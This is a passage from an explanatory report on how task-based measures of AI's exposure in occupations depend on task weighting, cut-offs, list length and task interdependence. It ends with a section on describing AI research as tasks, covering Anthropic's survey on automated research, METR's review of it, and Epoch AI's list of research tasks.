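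The durations were harder to estimate because no public data set covers them. When the team asked a language model for durations directly, the answers implied more working time than people have. The team instead had GPT-5.2 compare every pair of tasks within each occupation and judge which takes longer each time it is done. They discarded the pairs that the model could not separate or was unsure about, and combined the remaining answers into a ranking from longest to shortest.

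Finally, they turned the ranking into durations with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. The tasks had to fill a seven-hour day, leaving an hour for breaks and unlisted work, and a task ranked as longer had to have a longer duration. Of the solutions that met these constraints, they used the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. In 64% of occupations no solution met every constraint, so the team dropped parts of the ranking, starting with the shortest task.

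To check the ranking, the team recruited human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives, and kept the answers of 10 or 11 people in each occupation. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, and the team combined their answers into one ranking per occupation. The correlation between the workers' ranking and the estimated one (Kendall's *τ*) ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 75% to 83% of pairs. The typical worker agreed with the combined ranking about as closely as the estimated ranking did. For customer service representatives, the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

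This check supports the order of the durations but not the hours themselves, which also depend on the frequencies and the linear program. To see how far the hours could vary within the constraints, the team searched for the solution that differed most from the published one while still satisfying them. On average, the difference was equivalent to moving about one hour of the seven-hour day from one task to another. An occupation's exposure could therefore be wrong by several percentage points even if the order of the durations is right. Splitting a task and rerunning the whole procedure on the longer list could also change the estimates, so it is safer to divide the hours already estimated for the task among its parts.

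The team then compared these time weights with weights that count core tasks double, using the same exposure ratings.

| Occupation | Core tasks count double | Weighted by time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

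Planning, record-keeping and referrals are exposed tasks that make up much of massage therapists' task list but take up little of their day. Actuaries' unexposed tasks include negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies, but most of their time probably goes to analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which are exposed. Weighting tasks by time lowered the estimated exposure of most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones.

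They also replaced 11 of the occupations on the list of the 25 most exposed. Nine of those removed are clerical or customer service occupations, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. The additions include actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers.

All 11 occupations that left the top 25 still have at least 60% of their working time exposed, and for four of them, including bookkeeping clerks, that share rose. They left because other occupations rose further, which raised the score needed for 25th place from 73% to 87%. With a cut-off of 50%, all 11 count as exposed under both sets of weights. Four of the occupations that entered the top 25 (actuaries, economists, judicial law clerks, and training and development managers) cross that cut-off only when tasks are weighted by time.

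Weighting tasks by time removes the counting effect but can make the rounding effect worse, because mistakes in rating long tasks carry more weight. If raters call an actuary's statistical analysis fully exposed when AI could do only 60% of it, the error applies to a large part of the actuary's day. The longest tasks are therefore the ones most worth splitting.

### Why importance weights barely matter

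Some researchers have found that weighting tasks by importance makes almost no difference to occupation scores. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, rebuilt a 2018 measure of how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. Scores with importance weights and scores with equal weights had a correlation of 0.986. Steele and Cruz used equal weights so that they could score all 923 occupations, because only 659 had importance ratings. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports a correlation of 0.9995 between its occupation scores with and without importance weights. Eloundou and colleagues also tried importance weights and found no significant change, but they acknowledged that ignoring importance made barbers look oddly exposed.

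These results are compatible with the large changes from time weights. The effect of replacing equal weights can be written as a product:

change in exposure = spread of the relative weights × spread of the scores × correlation between the two

A task's relative weight is its weight divided by the weight it would have if all tasks counted equally. The spread is the standard deviation of these relative weights across the occupation's tasks. For the clerk, the relative weights by time are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, with a spread of 0.62. By importance they are about 1.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.0, with a spread of 0.15. With the same scores, weighting by time could therefore move the clerk's exposure about four times as far as weighting by importance.

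Weighting tasks by importance is much like weighting them equally, because importance ratings run only from 1 to 5 and most tasks that workers consider part of the job are in the upper half of the scale. Time spent varies far more, since a worker may spend hours a day on one task and minutes a month on another. A test of importance weights therefore provides little evidence about the effect of time weights.

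A high correlation can also hide changes that matter to readers. It describes the whole list of occupations, while press coverage usually concentrates on the most exposed. Large differences between occupations such as roofers and data clerks can keep the correlation high even if the 25 most exposed occupations change order. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, but can greatly change the number of occupations above a cut-off.

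The scores that Steele and Cruz rebuilt also vary little between occupations. They run from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so new weights could not change the typical occupation's score by much. This narrow range is another reason the choice of weights looked unimportant, though it does not by itself explain the high correlation, which does not depend on scale.

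Anthropic's usage measure seems insensitive even to time weights. Steele and Cruz note that Massenkoff and McCrory, who built it, found that weighting tasks by time hardly affected their results. Most tasks in the measure score zero, so scores vary little within most occupations and weighting has little effect.

### Counting workers or pay

Researchers also have to weight occupations when combining them into a national figure. Most weight by number of workers, but they can also weight by wages. Bouquet and Sheffi divided each occupation's workers and wages among its tasks according to each task's frequency-based share, and used GPT-4's labels from 2023 to sort the tasks by exposure.

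| Exposure of the task | Share of labour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 43% | 34% |
| Directly exposed | 15% | 15% |
| Exposed only with additional software | 42% | 51% |

With half credit for tasks that need additional software, about 36% of labour and 41% of pay are exposed. The pay share is higher because those tasks are more common in well-paid occupations. The labour share better measures how much working time AI could affect, while the pay share better measures how much of employers' spending it could affect. The pay figures assume that a worker earns the same hourly rate for every task.

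### What the 80% and 19% mean

Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These two best-known figures from the study come from the same scores and differ only in the cut-off.

"Half" is a loose description of the higher cut-off. The score gives half credit to tasks that need additional software, so an occupation can reach 0.5 in several ways. For example, half of its tasks could be directly exposed and the rest not exposed at all, or all of its tasks could be exposed only with additional software. A worker can therefore belong to the 19% even if a chatbot alone could not halve the time needed for any of their tasks.

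The share above the cut-off depends heavily on how much credit a task gets if it is exposed only with additional software. Based on the human annotators' labels, about 3% of workers are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed if only direct exposure counts, and up to 49% are if exposure through additional software gets full credit. When each occupation's tasks count equally, 2.3% of occupations reach the cut-off with no credit for additional software, 21.6% with partial credit and 47.3% with full credit.

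Average exposure varies much less than the number of workers above the cut-off. In Mouchel and colleagues' calculations for the 2023 GPT-4 labels, raising the credit for additional software from a quarter to a half increased the average worker's exposure only from 0.25 to 0.35, but more than tripled the number of workers in occupations above 0.5. This is because many workers are in occupations that score just below the cut-off, so a modest rise in scores takes them over it.

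The average and the share above a cut-off can move in opposite directions. When Mouchel and colleagues replaced the 2023 scores with their calibrated index, average exposure among the best-paid fifth of workers fell from 0.50 to 0.42, but the share of these workers in occupations above 0.5 rose from 34.2% to 38.4%. A researcher could therefore report that well-paid workers are either less or more exposed than the 2023 scores suggested, depending on the measure.

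Cut-offs can also affect the scores. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 and counted a work activity as covered by AI if it made up at least 0.05% of use. Depending on the cut-off, almost none or almost all of the workforce can be in occupations with at least half of their work covered. The team chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with none or all of their activities covered, which makes it useful for comparing occupations. The cut-off hardly affects how occupations rank, and the team advises relying more on comparisons than on the absolute scores.

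### How the length of the list affects a cut-off

A longer task list can change how many occupations pass a cut-off even if the average exposure stays the same. Suppose the cut-off is half of an occupation's tasks, every task counts equally, and each has a 30% chance of being exposed, independently of the others. An occupation with 5 tasks needs at least 3 exposed tasks to pass, and one with 20 tasks needs at least 10. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of passing is about 16% for the first and 5% for the second.

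| Tasks on the list | Chance that at least 10% are exposed | Chance that at least half are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 5% |

Going from 5 tasks to 20 raises the share of occupations at or above the lower cut-off from 83% to 99% and cuts the share at or above the higher one by about two thirds. A study with a long task list could therefore report that AI affects nearly every occupation but that very few are highly exposed. A study with a short list could report fewer affected occupations but more highly exposed ones, even though average exposure is 30% in both.

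This happens because chance differences average out over more tasks. The standard deviation of an occupation's exposure is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*), which is about 20 percentage points for 5 tasks and 10 points for 20. With 20 tasks, most occupations are close to 30%, which is above the 10% cut-off and below the 50% one. Very short lists also produce odd jumps. Going from 5 tasks to 6 raises the chance of reaching the 50% cut-off from 16% to 26%, because 3 exposed tasks are enough in both cases.

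The tasks of one occupation tend to get similar ratings, because a data entry clerk does most tasks at a computer and a roofer does most of them on a roof. This correlation reduces the effect of list length, since a new task that resembles the old ones adds little information.

In the human annotators' 2023 ratings, exposure has a standard deviation of 0.37 across tasks and 0.21 across occupations. If the tasks were independent, averaging 20 of them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.37 to about 0.08. The observed 0.21 suggests a correlation of about 0.3 between two tasks in the same occupation. Part of this correlation may come from the labelling method, which applied one label for a work activity to every task that involved it.

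The next table keeps the average chance at 30% but lets it vary between occupations, so that some have mostly exposed tasks and others have hardly any. The chances follow a beta distribution, a common choice for varying probabilities, set to give a correlation of 0.3.

| Tasks on the list | At least 10% exposed, independent | At least 10% exposed, correlated | At least half exposed, independent | At least half exposed, correlated |
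|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 16% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 5% | 26% |

In this example, the effect of list length disappears at the higher cut-off and shrinks from 16 percentage points to 10 at the lower one. If all tasks in an occupation always got the same rating, every figure in the table would be 30%. List length therefore probably matters most for low cut-offs such as 10%, and for occupations with very mixed tasks.

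Most comparisons involve task lists closer in length than 5 and 20 tasks. The middle half of occupations in Bouquet and Sheffi's data have between 16 and 27 tasks. The effect matters more when researchers compare O*NET, which has about 20 tasks per occupation, with the international classification ISCO-08, which has about 7.

### What to report

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by publishing the full distribution of exposure, meaning the share of workers at or above every possible cut-off. Eloundou and colleagues plotted this distribution for occupations. The curve shows whether many occupations are close to a cut-off, and so whether a small change in the scores would substantially change the headline figure.

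A study can summarize its results with the average exposure and the share of workers exposed at several cut-offs, such as 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. It can also give the number of workers within five percentage points of each cut-off. If that number is large, a change in the share from one year to the next may come from a few large occupations crossing the cut-off.

A study should at least report results with both equal weights and time weights. If the results agree, readers can ignore the choice of weights. If they disagree, time weights are usually the better basis for a statement about hours of work, and the difference shows how much the result depends on how the task list divides the work. The extra calculation is cheap, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent $250 on GPT-5.2 to rank the tasks of 876 occupations and have released their weights.

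Mouchel and colleagues recommend that any index meant for policy should state its weighting and cut-off and give its headline numbers under the plausible alternatives. They also stored every model's rating of every task, so they could recalculate their results without running the models again. Publishing task scores and weights separately lets other people recalculate the results too, including with cut-offs or weighting schemes that the original researchers did not consider.

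## Tasks that depend on one another

Anyone who adds up weighted task scores assumes that tasks are separable, meaning that using AI for one task leaves the time, quality and value of the others unchanged. The invented clerk's data entry would have to count for 6 hours whether or not AI also drafts the letters that use the data. Much work does not fit this assumption. When tasks depend on one another, a job can gain far more or far less from AI than its exposure score suggests. Splitting a task can then change the score even if researchers weight the parts by time and rate each part correctly.

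### Several steps, one check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, each about the size of an O*NET task. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also pass its output unchecked to the next AI step. They call a run of AI steps with one check at the end a chain. In their model, a task is whatever a person does or checks in one go, so the firm creates the tasks when it decides where to use AI. For example, if a data scientist has AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and checks only the report, the three steps become one task.

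If AI fails, the worker asks again until the result is right. The expected human time for a chain is therefore

time for one check of the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where each *q* is AI's chance of getting one step right. Multiplying them treats failures as independent. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no extra checks per attempt.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time.

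| Step | Time if a person does it | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total time of 35.4. But if AI does all three as a chain, the total is only 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. AI then does the middle step, although it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person working alone would be about twice as fast. The saving comes from the first step, which is slow to do and to check but which AI nearly always gets right. If a person did the middle step, someone would also have to do or check the first.

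In the same example, splitting the work lowers its exposure score. A person needs 39 units of time for all three steps, and the chain cuts this by 60%, so a rater who treats the steps as one task would call it exposed. A rater who treats them as three tasks would find that AI saves nothing on the first two and 44% on the last, and would call none of them exposed. Rating each task by the percentage of time saved does not fix this, because the separate savings add up to only 9% of the total time. They fall short of 60% because most of the chain's saving comes from checks that are no longer needed.

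The result depends on the final check catching any earlier mistake and taking no longer after three AI steps than after one. Someone who reads a finished report may not notice that AI fetched the wrong year's data. In the example, the final check could take about 9 units instead of 4 before the chain lost its advantage over the 35.4 arrangement.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps and bad at the other two. If the steps AI does well alternate with those it does badly, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the two steps AI does well are next to each other, the firm can chain them, and the work takes about 24 units. An exposure index built from an unordered list gives both workflows the same score.

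Chains can also make AI progress look uneven. Demirer and colleagues consider a workflow with one easy and one hard step, and work out which arrangement takes the least time as AI improves. As AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 50% to 92%, the firm uses it only for that step, and the total time falls from 14 units to about 10.3. As the rate rises from 92% to 99%, the firm has AI do both steps as a chain, and the time falls to about 4.5 units.

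### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

If firms and workers use AI in chains, tasks done with AI should tend to be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of which O*NET tasks people use Claude for. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a language model, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They then compared tasks that belong to the same detailed work activity but appear in different occupations, using 10,708 tasks in all.

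The table shows how many percentage points more likely a task is to be done with AI when a nearby task is.

| Nearby task done with AI | All tasks compared | Within the same occupational group | Within the same detailed activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two places before | 5 | 0 to 1 | −1 |
| Just before | 11 | 5 to 6 | 5 |
| Just after | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Two places after | 4 | −1 to 0 | 0 |

About half of the raw 11 points reflects differences between kinds of occupation. The remaining 4 to 6 points are still sizeable compared with the share of O*NET tasks in the data that are done with AI, which is only about 13%. The effect disappears for tasks two places away, which fits the short runs that Demirer and colleagues found. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in a typical random reshuffling but shorter than the long chains in the theory.

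These are associations, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and the data do not record whether anyone passed AI's output from one task to the next without checking it. Other explanations are possible. A language model asked to order a list may put similar tasks next to each other, and AI may simply be good at both. Anthropic's sorting program could also assign the same kind of conversation to two tasks with similar wording. Ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions, but that does not rule out either explanation.

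A second data set does not rely on the language model to order the steps. It comes from APQC, a productivity research organisation whose members document business processes such as procurement in the order people carry out the steps. Runs of AI steps averaged 1.16 steps, again longer than chance would produce. Demirer and colleagues also found that AI was used less when the exposed steps were scattered through a process. Across 525 process groups, a group one standard deviation more fragmented had a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower, for the same share of exposed steps. The labels are a weakness, because the researchers had to take each step's label from the O*NET task with the most similar wording.

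In O*NET occupations, the same relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. The February version of the paper had reported a substantial relationship, so Demirer and colleagues now have less support for this prediction. The evidence for links between adjacent tasks is better than the evidence that the arrangement of a whole job matters.

### When task qualities multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a different kind of dependence, in which poor work on one task spoils the rest. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a newsletter essay on the model, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but not all of it.

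In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and the quality of a task a person does is proportional to the time spent on it. Machines do a task at a fixed quality. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each one better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a clerk has four tasks and spends 10 hours a week on each, and that 10 hours gives a quality of 1.

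| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.37 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0.06 |

Automating one task raises output by 19% even when the machine does it half as well as the clerk did. But automating a second task with the same machine cancels the gain, so whether the second task is worth automating depends on whether the first has been automated. An exposure index would rise by 25 points for each task regardless.

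These gains depend on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A clerk who spends 40 hours a week on visitors will not treat them four times as well as one who spends 10. If quality rose with the square root of time instead, automating one task perfectly would raise output to 1.54, not 2.37.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable. Their argument is convincing for wages, because a worker's remaining tasks become worth more. The number of jobs also depends on demand. As *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, employment grows only if demand rises more than in proportion to the fall in price. If automating two of a clerk's tasks lets the clerk produce four times as much and customers want no more than before,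 the employer needs only a quarter of the clerks, though a reader might expect half from an index of 50%. Exposure scores can therefore understate job losses as well as overstate them.

The essay also argues that jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are most at risk, because a firm that automates the last remaining task saves the whole wage. This is plausible, but the number of tasks in a job depends partly on who wrote the list, so counting tasks is a poor way to apply the argument unless each task needs a separate investment to automate.

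### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Most tasks are neither perfectly separable nor as tightly linked as in the O-ring model. Economists describe the cases in between with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For two tasks it is

*Y* = (*w*₁*x*₁^*ρ* + *w*₂*x*₂^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *Y* is total output, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of each task done, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that sum to 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. The tasks are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂.

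Suppose the tasks are drafting letters and checking them, with equal weights, and output starts at 1. AI then increases drafting while checking stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the drafting | Output with unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |
| Very large | 5.5 | No limit |

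The last row is the weighted sum that exposure studies use. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited drafting can at most double output, because checking then limits how much can be produced.

A longer task list also changes this limit. If researchers split drafting into three entries and weight all four entries equally, the weight on checking falls from a half to a quarter, and the limit rises from 2 to 4. The counting effect therefore occurs in CES models as well as in weighted sums, and the solution is again to divide the original task's weight among its parts.

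In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to the whole economy. They use an elasticity below 1, so the least productive tasks, or weak links, limit total output. Using US data, they calculate that nearly all growth in private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Better machines would still have improved the tasks already automated, but the remaining tasks would have limited output.

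In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future, faster automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. These numbers are a weak guide to the effects of AI because they calibrated the model to the past pace of automation. They also call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks automated. The general argument does not depend on the exact numbers. In their model, weak links limit output only while people still do those tasks, and if machines take over every task, growth becomes explosive.

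Choosing the right elasticity for a given task list is hard. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures substitution between capital and labour across the economy, which may differ from substitution between two tasks in one job. The estimate can also depend on how researchers group the work. *Execution and Evaluation* separates doing a task from checking it. AI can replace people in doing the task (an elasticity above 1), but more doing cannot replace checking (an elasticity below 1). A researcher who combines the two may find an elasticity below 1 and wrongly conclude that AI and people are complements in both. Researchers should therefore not apply an elasticity estimated for broad tasks to a finer list.

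### One success rate, many step rates

Task size also matters when researchers set a minimum success rate. Suppose AI does a whole job correctly 60% of the time, the job requires every step to be right, and failures are independent. If researchers divide the job into *n* equally difficult steps, AI's success rate on each step is the *n*th root of 0.6.

| Steps in the job | Success on each step if the job succeeds 60% of the time | Success needed on each step for the job to succeed 80% of the time |
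|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The same AI system doing the same job looks 95% reliable per step when the job is divided into ten steps and 99% reliable when it is divided into fifty. If researchers count a step as automatable when AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, none of the ten steps qualifies and all of the fifty do, so the job's measured exposure would go from 0% to 100%. They can avoid this by setting the required success rate for the whole job and calculating the rate for each step from it, as in the last column.

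Failures are rarely independent, and the effect is smaller when they share a cause. If AI misunderstands the request 40% of the time and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise gets every step right, it succeeds 60% of the time on each step and on the whole job, however many steps there are. The first-attempt success rate per step can also be lower than the table suggests if AI repairs some of its mistakes. If it gets each of ten steps wrong 10% of the time but notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the job still succeeds about 60% of the time. Multiplying the ten first-attempt rates of 90% would give only 35%.

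The time a worker saves depends on how they check the work as well as on the success rate of each step. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, each check takes 6 minutes, and the worker repeats failed work. Checking every step separately takes about 63 minutes on average, while checking only at the end takes about 10, because the job needs an average of 1.67 attempts. Checking every step would be quicker only if the final check took more than about 38 minutes.

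### Exposure spread thin or gathered in a few tasks

Two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently if AI affects every task a little in one and a few tasks a lot in the other. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied this with CVs and job adverts from 2010 to 2023. They identified the AI applications that each firm's own staff had built and measured how closely each one matched the O*NET tasks of the firm's occupations. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers used a source of variation that does not depend on growth, namely whether the universities a firm had long hired from happened to produce more AI graduates.

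An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's employment over five years. If exposure was also one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the occupation gained back about 7.5%. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to whether workers can spend the time saved on other tasks. A customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's work, but software that files expense reports frees people for their other tasks. These results support the focus mechanism, though the data end before generative AI was widely used.

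Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found a similar pattern in US census data and patents going back to 1850. Average exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over a decade, and concentration one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7 points more growth. Three of the researchers worked on both studies and the model is nearly the same, so this is not independent confirmation. The relationship was also much weaker between 1880 and 1920.

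Both measures come from the task list. Schmidt and colleagues calculate concentration as the average squared difference between each task's exposure and the occupation's mean exposure. If all ten tasks in an occupation have an exposure of 0.3, its concentration is 0. If three have an exposure of 1 and seven have 0, the mean is still 0.3 but the concentration is 0.21.

Suppose an occupation has four tasks that all score 0.5, and an editor splits each into one half that scores 1 and another that scores 0. The mean stays at 0.5, but concentration rises from 0 to 0.25. Anyone who applied the estimated relationship to the new list would predict better employment prospects, although the work has not changed. Comparisons between occupations might remain valid if every occupation's list became finer to the same degree, but they could be misleading if some occupations were described in much more detail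 than others.

### When a finer list finds real opportunities

Splitting work into finer tasks can overlook chains and make AI look more reliable than it is, but broad tasks can hide real opportunities for AI. Whether a finer list reveals those opportunities depends largely on where the steps fall and who has to check them.

Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block before the class, while a tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose both spend 20 hours a week on teaching, including 8 hours of preparation that AI can do.

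Rated as a single task, neither job is exposed, because AI could save at most 40% of the time. This rating misses a real saving for the lecturer. If AI does the 8-hour block of preparation and the lecturer spends an hour checking it, the lecturer saves 7 hours, or 35% of the week. The tutor's 8 hours of preparation come in 32 bursts of 15 minutes. If asking AI and checking its answer takes 10 minutes each time, the tutor saves 2 hours and 40 minutes, or 13%. A finer list with an entry for "preparing materials" would show 40% of the work as exposed in both jobs, which is close to the lecturer's saving but about three times the tutor's.

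Defining tasks broadly can also make a bottleneck look more permanent than it is. Suppose each letter needs both drafting and checking, and a clerk spends half the time on each. If AI drafts the letters instantly, the clerk can finish at most twice as many, as long as "checking" remains a single task that only a person can do. But checking may consist mostly of comparing names, dates and totals with the file, with only a fifth of the checking time spent deciding whether the letter promises something the office cannot deliver. If AI could also do the comparisons reliably, the clerk would finish ten times as many letters, five times the limit implied by the two-task list.

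The finer list is right only if the clerk can stop making the comparisons. If the clerk has to repeat them because AI sometimes misses a wrong total, the limit stays close to two, whatever the scores for the separate parts. Timing a clerk on complete letters, including checks and corrections, would be a better test than rating either list.

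## Describing AI research as tasks

AI systems now do part of the research that produces new AI systems, and AI companies and outside researchers want to know how large that part is. If AI could do all of it, progress in AI might speed up sharply. The task-based methods described so far could measure AI's share of the research, but they need a list of AI research tasks, and the national list is too broad to provide one.

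The closest occupation to AI research in O*NET is computer and information research scientists, which had 40,300 employees in 2024. O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists 15 tasks for them. Six are about running a department: scheduling work, setting goals and policies, setting performance standards, directing daily operations, helping with staffing and training, and managing budgets. Others include maintaining network hardware, meeting vendors and joining projects in areas such as virtual reality. The list does not include preparing a data set, running an experiment or training a model.

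If every task counts equally, the six department tasks make up 40% of the occupation's score, even for a researcher who manages nobody. The more technical tasks are too broad to rate. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives the example of analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. This could describe almost everything an AI engineer does, so a single yes/no rating would cover most of the job, and the rounding effect would be about as large as possible. The occupation's 18 detailed work activities in O*NET are no finer, and include maintaining computer hardware and managing budgets.

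### Asking about the whole job

A company can do without a task list if it asks whether AI could do a whole job. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Each answer covered a whole job, as Frey and Osborne's labels did.

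METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey too weak to support the conclusion. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but noted that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the results downward.

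The wording could have had the same effect. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because software developers in its earlier trials had judged this badly. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage.

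METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Its more basic objection applies to any question about a whole job, because the answer can stay the same while AI takes over nine of the job's ten tasks. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, the right answer to Anthropic's question would still be "no", although research could be moving far faster.

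OpenAI set itself a goal closer to a task measure, which was to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has met this goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

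The intern goal is easier to test than the replacement of an employee because it specifies the kind of task and roughly how long it takes. But the definition does not give a required success rate, which heavily affects the length of task that AI can handle. It also leaves out how much of a researcher's work consists of well-defined tasks, so an intern who could do every such task might take over most of one researcher's week and very little of another's.

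### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profit organisations and universities how they spend their time. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. All eight said that coding and debugging took a lot of time, even for senior people. Planning seemed to take much less, although Owen found it hard to time because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

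Owen also asked what would happen if AI could do some sample tasks by itself. One task was to change a component of a model, retrain the model briefly and measure its performance. One researcher estimated that this would automate 60% of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The same task takes up very different shares of the two researchers' time. Eight interviews are too few to estimate an average, and the researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities date from 2024, but the interviews show why a list of research tasks needs time weights.

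In June 2026, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a list of more than sixty tasks, drawn from earlier research and their own brainstorming. They divided the work of an AI company into six stages.

| Stage | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing projects, continuing or dropping them, and allocating resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
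| Build | Code and data sets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, computer hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, models in use, and research from elsewhere |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

Each stage has several parts, and each part has its own tasks. The "Run" stage, for example, covers monitoring runs, keeping large groups of machines working, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI considered organising the list by the phases of building a model instead, such as initial training and the later training that shapes its behaviour, but decided against it because tasks like writing experiment code would appear under several phases.

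Denain, Kwon and Ho then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task noticeably | Most of the work, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
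| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

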